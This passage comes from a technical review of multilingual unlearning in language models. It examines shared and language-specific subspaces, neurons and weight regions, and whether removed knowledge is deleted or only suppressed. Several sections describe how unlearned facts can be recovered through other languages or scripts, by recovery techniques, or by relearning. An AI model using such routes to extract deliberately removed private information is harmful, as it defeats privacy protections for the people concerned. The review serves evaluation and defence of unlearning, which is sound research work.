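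Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce the last two patterns by chance. Adding 0.01 to Mixtral's scores would produce the Magistral pattern and explain why the unedited Magistral scores about 0.01 in these three languages, while every other unedited model in the 10% tests scores below 10⁻¹¹. Lizzo and Heck do not comment on any of this.

An error in compiling the tables is one possible cause. Whatever the cause, the Magistral scores are weak evidence of progress between generations, and the gradient-difference results for Mixtral and Aya-23 need checking. UNLEARN's scores on Llama 3 and Aya-23 do not have these problems and agree closely between the two papers.

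### Removing the shared subspace and the residuals

For the central experiment, Lizzo and Heck used UNLEARN to estimate the shared subspace and each language's residual for the cTOFU facts, by a procedure they don't fully specify. They then removed each of these parts in a separate edit:

| Part removed | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Shared subspace | Passed in every language, with similar scores | Stayed high in every language |
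| One language's residual | High in that language, with little or no forgetting in the others | Fell modestly in that language and hardly changed in the others |

The results match the prediction for both the shared and the language-specific parts. In the January abstract, harm to "all languages" means the loss of the target facts shown in the first row.

The scores appear only in a chart, without the model's name. Aya-23 is the most likely candidate because it is the model in the preceding plot of the subspaces and the only one with results for all seven versions, but neither paper confirms this.

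Without the numbers, it is hard to know how selective the removals were. The January abstract also reports "minimal degradation" from subspace projection, but Llama 3 lost between 14% and 31% of its utility in the languages other than English when Lizzo and Heck used UNLEARN in English. The "high" utility in the central experiment could therefore still include a noticeable loss. The two papers also differ slightly on the effect of removing a residual, since "only" the targeted language showed high forget quality in the January paper, while the removal "primarily" affected that language in the October paper.

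### Do the removals show an interlingua?

If the chart is right, the model needs both the shared subspace and a language's residual to answer questions about the invented authors in that language. Removing a residual caused forgetting, which suggests that the shared subspace is not enough by itself. The model's need for the shared subspace is also evidence against completely separate copies of the facts in each language, provided that the subspace really is shared.

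Removing either the shared subspace or a residual made the model forget the facts in the targeted language, so this test does not show that either is primary. Lizzo and Heck nevertheless call the shared subspace the "primary carrier" of the facts, with a smaller contribution from each residual. Supporting that claim would require measuring how much each part contributes, and they do not report how many directions each part has or how much each removal changed the weights.

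The central experiment is also in some tension with the earlier results. The English subspace consists of the shared part and the English residual, and ordinary unlearning in English should remove both. If removing the shared part alone makes the model forget in every language, unlearning in English should too. But it failed in native-script Hindi, where forget quality was 0.0396 in Llama 3 and 0.0398 in Aya-23. The reverse result is harder to explain. Unlearning in native-script Hindi should also remove the shared part, but forget quality in English was only 0.00165 in Llama 3 and 0.00837 in Aya-23.

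The utility scores are also hard to reconcile. Removing the shared part left Hindi utility high, and removing the English residual barely changed it. But ordinary unlearning in English cut Hindi utility by 31% in Llama 3 and 35% in Aya-23, where it also cut Chinese utility by 46%. Losses this large are surprising, even though two edits that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

There are at least three possible explanations:

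- **The shared subspace was a better estimate.** A subspace estimated from one language contains noise and directions unrelated to the facts. Comparing several languages could filter these out. The success of joint unlearning fits this explanation, which would support the interlingua hypothesis.
- **The "shared" subspace was really a collection of each language's own directions.** Leaving one language out of the estimate and then testing it would check this.
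- **The edits had different strengths.** Without the value of the blending parameter α, readers can't rule out that a stronger edit caused forgetting where ordinary unlearning had narrowly failed.

Lizzo and Heck do not report removing a random subspace of the same size as a control, so an arbitrary edit might also have passed their tests. A random edit is unlikely to affect only one language, so the selective effect of removing the residuals is the stronger part of the evidence. But general damage to the model's Hindi could be just as selective, and the modest loss of utility in the targeted language is consistent with that explanation.

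Neither paper explains whether Lizzo and Heck trained one model on all the translations or a separate model on each. The unedited models failed the forget-quality test by a wide margin in every language, so they had apparently learned something about the authors in each one. But a model that learns the same fact from seven parallel texts might store it differently from one that learns it mostly from English text during pretraining. In October, Lizzo and Heck warned that invented facts may not behave like real personal information.

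Lizzo and Heck seem to have found one weight edit that made at least one model forget a group of invented authors in every language they tested, and other edits that did so mainly in a single language. This is some evidence that the model's answers depend on both shared and language-specific weights, but it doesn't show that the shared weights hold a language-neutral version of each fact. Such edits would be useful to developers even if the shared weights hold no such version.

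### Evidence from other groups

Nobody else appears to have published a replication of the two removals. Two other groups have studied how forgetting spreads between languages, using translated versions of TOFU. Because they used training-based methods, they tested whether languages share something that unlearning can affect, but not whether Lizzo and Heck have identified it.

Farashah and colleagues taught Aya-Expanse the facts in all ten languages they studied, then made it unlearn them in one and compared the probability of the true answers before and after unlearning. Unlearning in English reduced this probability in Russian to 38% of its earlier value, while unlearning in Russian reduced it in English to 20%. Forgetting therefore spread more strongly to English than from it. Lizzo and Heck generally found the opposite and suggested this was because their models had seen more English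 in training.

Forgetting spread between languages in a similar pattern for all three methods that Farashah and colleagues tried, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.92. It tended to spread further between languages with similar syntax, but syntactic distance explained only 12–16% of the variation. If the facts were in a single subspace that every language used equally, we would expect forgetting to spread more evenly.

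Xiang and colleagues provide better evidence of sharing because they taught each model the facts in only one language. After learning them in Turkish, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 11% of the English questions about the authors to be forgotten. The model can't have had much of a separate English copy, yet unlearning in English still lowered its Turkish score by the 55 points reported earlier. Scores for the authors it was supposed to keep changed very little, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

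Script may account for part of this transfer, since unlearning in English had much less effect on facts learned in Russian or Chinese than on facts learned in Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet. The averages over five different groups of authors had margins of error of about eight points for Turkish, seven for Chinese and three for Russian, so the difference between Turkish and the other two is too large to be noise.

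Xiang and colleagues also found that a model may be able to use a fact but fail to express it in a particular language. After learning the facts in English, Qwen answered 11% of the German questions correctly in German. When they told it to answer the German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. The gains were 30 points for Russian questions, 29 for Chinese and 27 for Turkish. Language pairs with larger gains tended to show more transfer of forgetting (correlation 0.50).

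The model's activations fit this explanation. Hidden states for an English question and its translation were similar through most of the network and diverged in the late layers, where the model prepares its answer. They diverged less when the model was instructed to answer in English. Xiang and colleagues point out that similar hidden states do not prove that the model retrieves the same fact in both languages.

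This suggests another interpretation of Lizzo and Heck's residuals. The Hindi residual might help the model turn a shared fact into a Hindi answer. Removing it would then look like forgetting in Hindi even though the fact was still there. One could test this by removing the Hindi residual, asking the questions in Hindi and telling the model to answer in English. Correct answers would indicate that the residual helps the model express the fact in Hindi rather than store it.

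## The same test applied to language ability

Removing a Hindi residual might damage the model's Hindi in general instead of deleting a fact. Several groups have targeted language ability itself by removing the parts of a model that seem to matter for every language, or for just one, and then measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text. Most remove individual weights or neurons rather than subspaces.

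### A core region in Llama 2

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, ranked the weights of Llama 2 by how much the prediction loss would change if they set each weight to zero. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every weight, so they used an approximation:

importance of θ ≈ |gθ|

Here θ is the weight and g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as θ changes. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 has an importance of 0.1.

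They calculated these scores while training the model further on Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, and added up the scores for all six. Then they set the top 3% of weights in each matrix to zero and measured perplexity in 30 languages. These are some of the results for the 7B model:

| Language | Used to find the region? | Before | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
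| Russian | Yes | 12.1 | 170,777 | 13.7 |
| Vietnamese | Yes | 5.8 | 40,127 | 6.6 |
| English | No | 7.7 | 16,573 | 8.4 |
| Tamil | No | 4.2 | 381,071 | 5.0 |
| Swahili | No | 75.9 | 29,234 | 89.4 |

Perplexity rose above 40,000 in all 11 languages in their main comparison, for both the 7B and 13B models. Performance also collapsed in the 24 languages they had not used to find the region, so the region does not consist only of weights that each serve one of the six languages they did use.

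The sizes of these numbers mean little. Llama 2 chooses among 32,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a perplexity of 32,000. A higher perplexity means that the model gives the correct tokens less probability, on average, than random guessing would. Removing only the top 1% gave even worse scores, such as 67.6 million in Arabic, compared with 127,208 at 3%.

The random control is also weaker than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues matched the number of weights changed but not the size of the change. Their score is generally higher for large weights, so the real edit probably changed each matrix more than the random one did.

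A retraining experiment gives better evidence of sharing. Zhang and colleagues removed the top 1% and then trained the model on Chinese text only. When training could change the removed weights, 2,000 samples brought both Chinese and English back to roughly their original perplexity. When they held those weights at zero, Chinese recovered after 200,000 samples, but English perplexity was still 5,302. The same amount of training with the weights free to change left English perplexity at 449, because so much Chinese text made the model forget English. The removed weights therefore seem to do the same job for both languages. But weights that the model needs for processing any input, linguistic or not, would produce the same results.

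### Regions for one language

To find a region for a single language, Zhang and colleagues took the top 1% of weights for that language and discarded any that were also in the top or bottom 1% for one of the other five. They removed each region from the 7B model and tested 11 languages:

| Region removed | Perplexity in that language | Other languages most affected | Largest rise in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
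| Russian | 12.1 → 41.4 | Ukrainian, 9.4 → 22.6 | 10% |
| Arabic | 6.8 → 135.0 | Persian, 6.5 → 43.4 | 19% |
| Spanish | 17.1 → 64.5 | Italian, 14.9 → 27.0; Portuguese, 15.3 → 26.9 | 10% |
| Korean | 5.0 → 13.1 | Japanese, 10.9 → 15.1 | 16% |
| Chinese | 8.6 → 12.1 | Japanese, 10.9 → 12.9 | 14% |
| Vietnamese | 5.8 → 27.8 | None | 11% |

Discarding weights that matter to the other five languages makes some of this selectivity automatic, but it doesn't explain the effects on Ukrainian or Persian, because neither language was used to choose the regions.

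Zhang and colleagues explain the damage to other languages by similarities in letters or sentence structure. Persian belongs to a different family from Arabic but uses a version of its alphabet, so script probably matters. Korean and Japanese use different scripts but have similar grammar, which suggests that script is not the only factor. The regions are therefore not strictly specific to one language.

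Another test used Arabic exam questions, leaving out those whose correct answer was A. Removing the Arabic region cut accuracy from 25.6% to 1.5%, while removing the Vietnamese region left it at 26.7%. The edit mostly changed which letter the model preferred, rather than removing knowledge. The original accuracy was about what guessing would give, and the average probability the model assigned to A rose from 0.36 to 0.64.

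### Computational lesions and brain recordings

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on six models, two sizes each of Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They trained each model further on novels in English, Chinese and French, one language at a time. For each language, they calculated a weight's importance by multiplying its absolute value by the sum of its absolute gradients during training.

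They then defined two kinds of region. The core region is the 1% of weights with the highest total importance:

core score = I_English + I_Chinese + I_French

For a language-specific region, they ranked all the weights in each language on a scale from 0 (least important) to 1 (most important) and compared the ranks:

English score = rank_English − the higher of rank_Chinese and rank_French

The 1% of weights with the highest English scores form the English region. Cui and colleagues selected the weights separately in each layer and component, so that no layer lost much more than another.

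Both definitions can select the wrong weights. A weight that matters only to English can enter the core, because importances of 100, 1 and 1 have a larger sum (102) than importances of 30, 30 and 30 (90). A weight with ranks of 0.6 for English and 0.1 for each of the other two languages gets an English score of 0.5, while one with ranks of 0.99, 0.7 and 0.6 gets only 0.29. The English region can therefore include weights of middling importance to English and leave out some that are very important to it.

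Setting the core region to zero raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on English Wikipedia text from 6.75 to 3,792,672.75. It also reduced the separation between the model's activations for English, Chinese and French. These activations formed distinct clusters before the removal, and their separation score fell from 0.43 to 0.06 (1 would mean completely separate). Removing a language-specific region shifted that language's activations but kept the three clusters apart, and Cui and colleagues describe this damage to the model as more selective.

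Cui and colleagues also compared the models with fMRI recordings of brain activity from 112 people. These were native speakers of the three languages, who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for about 100 minutes. For each small volume of the brain, the researchers trained a linear regression to predict the recorded activity from the model's final-layer activations for the same words. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the recordings on parts of the story held out from training.

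Removing the core region reduced this correlation by 60.32% on average across the whole brain. The reduction was larger for English and Chinese than for French. Removing a language-specific region had a smaller effect, mostly on predictions for native speakers of that language. Removing the English or French region also affected predictions for speakers of the other language more than predictions for Chinese speakers.

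The brain recordings add little to the evidence about how the model is organized. If an edit damages the model's English, the model's activations for an English story will carry less information, and predictions for English listeners will get worse however the brain works. The recordings are therefore another measure of the model's ability in each language. Cui and colleagues removed random weights as a control, but acknowledge that the loss of predictive power could partly reflect general damage to the model. They suggest removing different amounts and comparing edits that do equal damage to language modelling.

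### Neurons that serve one language

In *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024) treated each entry in an MLP's hidden layer as a neuron. They looked for neurons in BLOOM-7B1 that contributed unusually strongly to the similarity between activations for different texts in the same language, then switched those neurons off and measured perplexity in nine languages.

Selectivity varied greatly between languages. Switching off the Indonesian neurons raised perplexity by 1,498% in Indonesian and by 3–6% in the other languages. Switching off the English neurons raised it by 22% in English and 3–5% elsewhere. But switching off the Arabic neurons, which made up 9.4% of the total, raised it by 309% in Arabic and by between 47% and 109% in every other language. Switching off a random 10% raised it by 10–13%, so the Arabic set must include neurons that the model also uses for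 other languages.

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, found much weaker selectivity in Llama 2 7B. They traced the model's output backwards to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it, chose neurons for each of three languages, and switched them off. Accuracy on a different multiple-choice test for each language was:

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
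| English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |

Le and Li describe the neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it. Even that seems too strong for two of the three sets, the Chinese and the English. Switching off the Chinese neurons hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese, and switching off random neurons hurt Chinese more than switching off the Chinese neurons did. Guessing would score about 25% on these tests, so switching off the English neurons removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing in English but three-quarters of it in Vietnamese.

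An older selection method, which picks neurons that are active mostly in one language, did even worse in the same study. Switching off the neurons it picked usually did less damage than switching off random ones, so activity is again a poor guide to which neurons the model depends on.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports much cleaner results for Llama-3.1-8B. The method compares the full range of each neuron's activations in seven languages, rather than only how often the neuron is active. It then replaces the selected neurons' activations with their averages in the other languages, which is a gentler change than setting them to zero. Changing the English neurons multiplied English perplexity by about 4.3, whereas changing those chosen by two earlier methods had no measurable effect.

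This study also has an unusually good random control. The researchers chose random neurons in the same layers and shifted them by the same number of standard deviations. On average, shifting the selected neurons multiplied perplexity in their own language by about 3.3, while shifting the random ones raised it by about 1%, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the damage.

Chinese was the exception, since changing the neurons specific to it had almost no effect. Changing 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese multiplied perplexity by about 3.5 in Chinese and 2.5 in Japanese, which is another example of partial sharing between languages.

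Some of these neurons may only mark which language is in use. When the researchers changed certain English neurons along with those of a target language, the model switched from English to the target language about 75% of the time. Higher perplexity on English text could therefore be partly due to the model assigning more probability to words in another language. But changing a language's neurons also lowered reading-comprehension accuracy in that language by 4.9 points and barely lowered it in the others, so language switching is probably not the whole explanation.

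### Damage to every language may only show fragility

Zhang and colleagues found that changing a single number could ruin Llama 2 13B. Before each layer uses a hidden state, a normalization step multiplies each entry by its own learned weight. When the researchers reset one such weight in an early layer to 1, its value before training, perplexity on Chinese text rose from 5.865 to 83,224. Resetting either of two other weights in the same step had no noticeable effect.

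The rest of the model has adapted to the value of this one number, but that does not mean the number contains a shared representation of language. Similarly, an edit that damages every language may show only that the model cannot work without the part removed.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found small groups of such neurons in all 21 models they tested. Switching off three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from 10 to about 22,000 and reduced its scores to zero on every benchmark, including code and multilingual maths. They found the same neurons whether the input text was in English, French, German, Chinese or Spanish. By the usual criteria, these neurons would count as a shared language region.

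Zhang and Cui's method may be especially likely to pick out parts like these. A weight's gradient grows with the input it receives, so if an entry of the hidden state is very large for almost every text, the weights that act on it will tend to have high importance in every language. Llama 2 has a few such "outlier" entries.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether these outliers explained the collapse. Removing the rows and columns for the most important entry from the 13B model raised perplexity to 5,218. When they kept the two outlier entries and removed the next most important one, perplexity rose only to 11.1. But removing ten entries while keeping the outliers still raised it to 513,998. The outliers therefore explain much of the model's sensitivity to small edits, though other parts of the core region are also necessary.

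Importance scores can also be misleading because they measure one weight at a time. Qin and colleagues found four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that had little effect individually. Switching off any three raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, but switching off all four raised it to 1.6 million. Adding up the effects of small, separate changes would not have predicted this increase.

The cTOFU experiments could check whether the model kept its general ability, but that check isn't available when the edit targets language ability itself. One alternative would be to test the edited model on sequences with little linguistic content, such as repeated strings of random tokens. If the model can no longer continue those either, the edit has probably damaged something more basic than language.

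General fragility can also explain damage to only one language, though less easily. Setting a random 5% of Llama 2 7B's weights to zero raised perplexity by 21% in English, 60% in Arabic and 74% in Swahili. An edit with no connection to Hindi could therefore hurt Hindi more than English. To rule this out, an experimenter also needs to show that another edit hurts English more than Hindi.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for this two-way pattern with Chinese and English in 17 models. They switched off the neurons with the highest product of gradient and activation for each language. Switching off the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but switching off the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

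The result also depended on how the neurons were chosen. When they were ranked by differences in activation instead, English and Chinese each passed in seven of the nine models. A failure to find neurons specific to English may therefore be due to the selection method rather than the model.

### What weights, neurons and subspaces can isolate

Switching off a neuron is also a projection, but only along that neuron's axis. Suppose a layer represents something in Hindi along (0.6, 0.8) and something in Spanish along (0.8, −0.6). Setting the first entry to zero leaves (0, 0.8) for Hindi and (0, −0.6) for Spanish, which removes more of the Spanish part than the Hindi part. Setting both entries to zero removes both parts completely. Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) removes the Hindi part and leaves the Spanish part unchanged.

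Subspaces are therefore better suited to information spread over many entries. In experiments on concepts, Wu and colleagues found that forcing the single neuron most associated with a concept to stay active only made the output worse, while adding a direction averaged from many activations steered the model towards the concept.

Individual weights can capture changes that a small subspace would miss. Setting the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix to zero changes only 0.02% of its weights, but if none of the diagonal weights was already zero, the change has rank 4,096. UNLEARN, with k = 16, could capture at most 16 of its directions. Neurons are also more natural units inside an MLP than in the hidden state, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

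These choices affect which random control is fair. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that zeroing selected hidden-state entries lowered accuracy about as much as zeroing random ones, but removing random neurons inside the attention and MLP components lowered it by less than 1%. A random-neuron control would therefore be too easy to beat in an experiment that edits the hidden state.

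Agreement between methods can help identify the neurons specific to a language. In the seven-language neuron study, the new method and an older one based on how often neurons are active both chose 989 neurons. Changing these did 203 times as much damage to their own language as to the others. The ratio was 75 for neurons chosen only by the new method and 5 for those chosen only by the older one. The first two ratios are imprecise because the damage to other languages was close to zero, but the neurons chosen only by the older method were clearly less selective.

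The broader agreement between this work and Lizzo and Heck's is less persuasive. Studies of weights, neurons and subspaces all suggest that some parts of a model serve many languages and others mainly serve one or a few. But Zhang and Cui used almost the same importance score, so Cui's study is closer to a replication in more models than to independent confirmation. UNLEARN also uses gradients to learn its matrices. If a few outlier entries dominate those gradients, all three methods could find a "shared" part merely because of those outliers.

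Lizzo and Heck could check this by measuring how much of their shared subspace lies along the outlier entries, then repeating the removal with that part excluded. If the model still forgot the invented authors in every language and kept its general abilities, the outliers could not explain the result.

A similar comparison would help interpret the Hindi residual. Hindi neurons and attention layers both add to the hidden state along fixed output directions. An experimenter could measure how much of the residual's output lies in the directions of the Hindi neurons in the same layer, using random neurons as a baseline. A large overlap would suggest that the residual supports Hindi in general. If the overlap were small and removing the residual still made the model forget the authors only in Hindi, the residual would be more likely to carry something specific to the facts about them.

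## Whether the removed knowledge is gone or only suppressed

A model that stops giving an answer may have lost the fact, or it may still contain it without outputting it. The difference matters most when anyone can download the model, because someone with the weights may be able to recover a suppressed fact.

The first worked example illustrates both cases. Projecting out the direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). The inputs (2, 1) and (2.6, 1.8) differ only along the deleted direction, and the edited matrix gives the same output, (0, 1), for both, so no later layer can recover the difference from that output. Suppose instead that an experimenter subtracts an estimate T with the right direction but a strength of 4 rather than 5. The unwanted response to (2, 1) falls from 10 to 2, which may be too weak to affect the answer, but multiplying it by 5 fully restores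 it.

### Unlearning in one language and asking in another

The results given earlier for unlearning in English come from a larger experiment, in which Xiang and colleagues tried all five of their languages. They used preference optimization to make Qwen2.5-7B refuse questions about two TOFU authors, then asked about those authors in the language in which it had learned the facts. The table shows how its score changed:

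| Taught and questioned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

Unlearning worked well within a language. Between languages, scores fell by more than 17 points in only three of the 20 results, all for pairs that use the Latin script. But a shared script did not guarantee a large drop, since unlearning in Turkish lowered the German score by only 8 points.

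Xiang and colleagues suggest that forgetting spreads best from languages with a lot of pretraining text, such as English and Chinese. Their table supports this for English but not for Chinese. Unlearning in English lowered the score in the other four languages by about 27 points on average, compared with 14 for German, 9 for Russian, 8 for Chinese and 5 for Turkish.

The pattern was similar when the model learned the facts in several languages at once. In a model taught in English, Chinese and Russian, unlearning in English lowered the English score by 93 points but the Chinese score by only 9 and the Russian score by 4. Unlearning in all three languages lowered the scores by 96, 94 and 85 points. A developer who knows which languages the model learned a fact in should therefore run the unlearning in all of them.

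### Recovering the lost answers

Xiang and colleagues compared the model's hidden states for the same question before and after unlearning. The states were almost identical through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the late ones. The similarity between an English question and its translations, described earlier, also persisted in the early and middle layers after unlearning. Both results would be expected if the model still retrieved the fact and unlearning only kept it from outputting the answer.

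A second analysis is less clear. In a plot of the hidden states along their two directions of greatest variation, the states for Chinese questions before and after unlearning had separated by layer 10. The states after unlearning did not return to those of a model that had never learned about the authors. Unlearning had evidently changed more than the last few layers, but it had not undone the original learning.

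The strongest evidence for suppression is that Xiang and colleagues recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B. They did this without retraining the unlearned models or using the forgotten facts, so much of the information must still have been in the weights. Some of it also came back in languages other than English. These figures are close to upper limits, because the researchers chose the settings that recovered the most.

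Xiang and colleagues saw the same pattern with gradient ascent and NPO as with refusal training, which might seem especially likely to leave facts in place. They tested simple facts about a few invented people. The models had learned these facts through fine-tuning, and the paper notes that facts from pretraining may respond differently.

### What removal of a shared subspace would have to achieve

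All three of these methods adjust the weights by training on the model's answers, so the finding does not directly cover subspace removal. Subspace removal would avoid the same problem only if it deleted the directions that the early and middle layers use to recall the fact. If the shared subspace only helped the model express a fact it had already recalled, removing it would stop the model from giving the answer in any language but leave the fact stored.

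The edit would also have to cancel the response completely, which UNLEARN does only if its estimate is exact. Finally, the rest of the model would have to contain no usable copy of the knowledge. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because UNLEARN leaves the MLPs unchanged.

Lizzo and Heck's UNLEARN edits every layer, so it has a better chance of reaching the stored fact than a method that mostly changes the late layers. Li and colleagues also report that MUTE's edits to middle layers remove knowledge rather than suppress it. But Lizzo and Heck measured only the probabilities of answers, and a model that had lost the facts could give the same probabilities as one that still stored them but didn't express them.

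### A benchmark with 174 languages and scripts

A model can be asked about a deleted fact in many more than five languages. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark covering 174 combinations of language and script, using translated questions from TOFU and from LUME, which includes invented biographies and short stories. They trained 103 versions of three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B), most of them in one language each, and produced 287 unlearned versions.

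Comparing unlearning methods is difficult if one has simply forgotten more than another. Skow and colleagues therefore stopped each run once it had removed at least 95% of the learned knowledge in the languages used for unlearning. They measured what remained elsewhere as

R = (p_unlearned − p_reference) / (p_taught − p_reference)

where each p is the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length, and the reference model never saw the forget set. If the probability is 0.80 after teaching, 0.35 after unlearning and 0.20 in the reference model, R is 0.25, so a quarter of the learned knowledge is still accessible. The amount removed is 1 − R.

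| | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed in the language used for unlearning | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removed when only the question changes language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removed when question and answer both change language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Still accessible in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

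Values above 100% mean the correct answer became less probable than in the reference model. Gradient difference averaged above 100% but still left about a quarter of the knowledge accessible in its worst language, so a good average doesn't rule out a serious failure in one language.

With SimNPO and RMU, changing the language of the answer exposed proportionally more of the unlearned knowledge than changing the language of the question alone. This fits the idea that unlearning partly suppresses answers in one language. But there was less knowledge to expose in absolute terms, because teaching the facts had raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in the language of teaching and by only 0.09 on average when both question and answer were in another language.

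The wording and script of the question also mattered. After unlearning with romanized Hindi questions, the probability of the correct answer to one question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was romanized, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in native script. The answers were in native script in both cases. By contrast, UNLEARN passed the forget-quality test in native-script Hindi after unlearning in romanized Hindi. This could be an advantage of editing a weight subspace, but the two studies used different models and measures, so a direct comparison is needed to test that.

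Skow and colleagues also checked the answers that the models wrote. They taught each of nine models the facts in six languages and tried unlearning in one, three or all six:

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that fully revealed the fact | Unreadable answers | Fall in probability of answers to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best set of three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
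| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Unlearning in more languages removed more knowledge but also produced more gibberish. A well-chosen set of three languages gave much of the benefit of all six, with less damage to other facts. The selection method, COVER, chooses languages whose hidden states closely match those of the omitted languages. In tests on new TOFU facts with six mostly low-resource languages, its sets left 7.8–27.3% less knowledge accessible in the omitted languages than an average set of three. Similar representations therefore seem to help forgetting spread between languages, as expected under the interlingua hypothesis.

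### Which languages spread forgetting best

Skow and colleagues taught nine models in six languages. English was the best single choice in eight of them, which agrees with the results of Xiang and colleagues, and Indonesian did better in the ninth. Even so, choosing English left between 64% and 77% of the knowledge accessible in the other languages.

Farashah and colleagues seem to disagree. They studied Aya-Expanse 8B in ten languages and concluded that forgetting does not spread mainly through the languages with the most data. One of their examples is the comparison described earlier, in which unlearning in Russian affected English more than unlearning in English affected Russian.

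That asymmetry depends heavily on the method. The table shows how much of the original probability of the true answer remained after each form of unlearning. The last two columns average over the other nine languages:

| Method | English → Russian | Russian → English | English → others | Russian → others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 50% | 46% | 55% | 62% |
| Gradient difference with a KL penalty | 38% | 20% | 46% | 34% |
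| NPO | 84% | 85% | 86% | 92% |

The English runs spread forgetting further than the Russian runs with two of the three methods. The Russian run spread it further only in the version with a KL penalty, but it also did more damage there to the facts the model should have kept. It reduced the probability of their answers in Russian to 56% of its earlier value, while the English run reduced it to 77% in English. Russian may therefore have looked better only because that run changed the model more. Skow and colleagues' stopping rule is meant to prevent this kind of mismatch.

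Although their conclusions differ, the three studies agree that English is usually the best single language to use and that no single language is enough. They differ more on which languages tend to retain facts. In Aya-Expanse, Hindi retained the most under all three methods, averaging 84% after gradient difference. Skow and colleagues found that Russian was the worst language in 27 of 70 models after RMU, but that no language was the worst in more than five models after SimNPO. A developer therefore can't rely on checking only a few languages known to be difficult.

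In one example of failed unlearning from Farashah and colleagues, a model that had unlearned in English gave the wrong literary prize for an invented author when asked in English, but correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. After unlearning in French, the model answered wrongly in both languages, but its French answer was a garbled name repeated over and over, so general damage may have contributed.

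The results for stereotypes differed from those for facts. Training the model in English to avoid stereotyped answers about nationalities reduced such answers in all ten languages. But the training also rewarded the answer "Unknown", so the model may have learned to choose that option more often in every language. That would be a useful change in behaviour, but it would not be evidence that the model had lost the stereotypes.

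### Passing a test and making information inaccessible

In October 2026, Lizzo and Heck argued that researchers should separate two claims. "Behavioural forgetting" means that the model appears to have forgotten the information when tested on a particular set of questions. "Information inaccessibility" is the stronger claim that nobody can recover the information by any of a stated set of methods. They call each way of reaching the information an access path, such as a translation, a paraphrase, another script or a deliberate attack.

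They argue that a benchmark tests only a sample of the paths to the information. UNLEARN passed in English and failed in native-script Hindi, so the English result could not have shown that the information was inaccessible. One failure is enough to show this, even if most other paths don't reach the information.

They consider the objection that testing many paths to the information takes a lot of resources, so a fixed benchmark may be a practical and sufficient standard. They reply that limited resources restrict what a developer can test but don't strengthen the conclusion. A developer who tests only in English can claim success on that benchmark, but not that the information is inaccessible.

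The reply seems right, but the evidence it gives does not fully support it, because a failed forget-quality test does not show that anyone can get the facts out of the model. The judged answers in the studies by Xiang's and Skow's groups are better evidence that someone can.

The objection also raises the problem of when a developer should stop testing, since there is no end to the possible paths, and the reply does not fully solve it. Lizzo and Heck accept that testing can never certify deletion and say that the relevant paths depend on the privacy claim. They propose three levels of testing, starting with the original questions, then changes of wording, language or script, and finally deliberate attempts at recovery, including relearning. The removal of the shared subspace has passed only a limited version of the second level, because they tested it in the languages and scripts of cTOFU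 but not with paraphrases or other changes.

### Relearning after removal

In a relearning test, researchers train an unlearned model further and check whether the lost knowledge returns. Nobody appears to have published such a test after removing a weight subspace with UNLEARN. Lizzo and Heck mention relearning only as something future benchmarks should include.

The nearest evidence comes from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which ranked directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activation space by how much the activations varied along them on the forget set. Unlearning mostly made changes along the few directions with the most variation. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but a much smaller share of the changes along directions with less variation.

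In their simplified mathematical model, the fraction of a change that relearning reverses is about

1 − exp(−cσ²t)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, t is the number of training steps and c is a constant. When ct = 1, a direction with a variance of 3 recovers by 95%, while one with a variance of 0.1 recovers by about 10%. Strong directions recover quickly because nearly every training example uses them.

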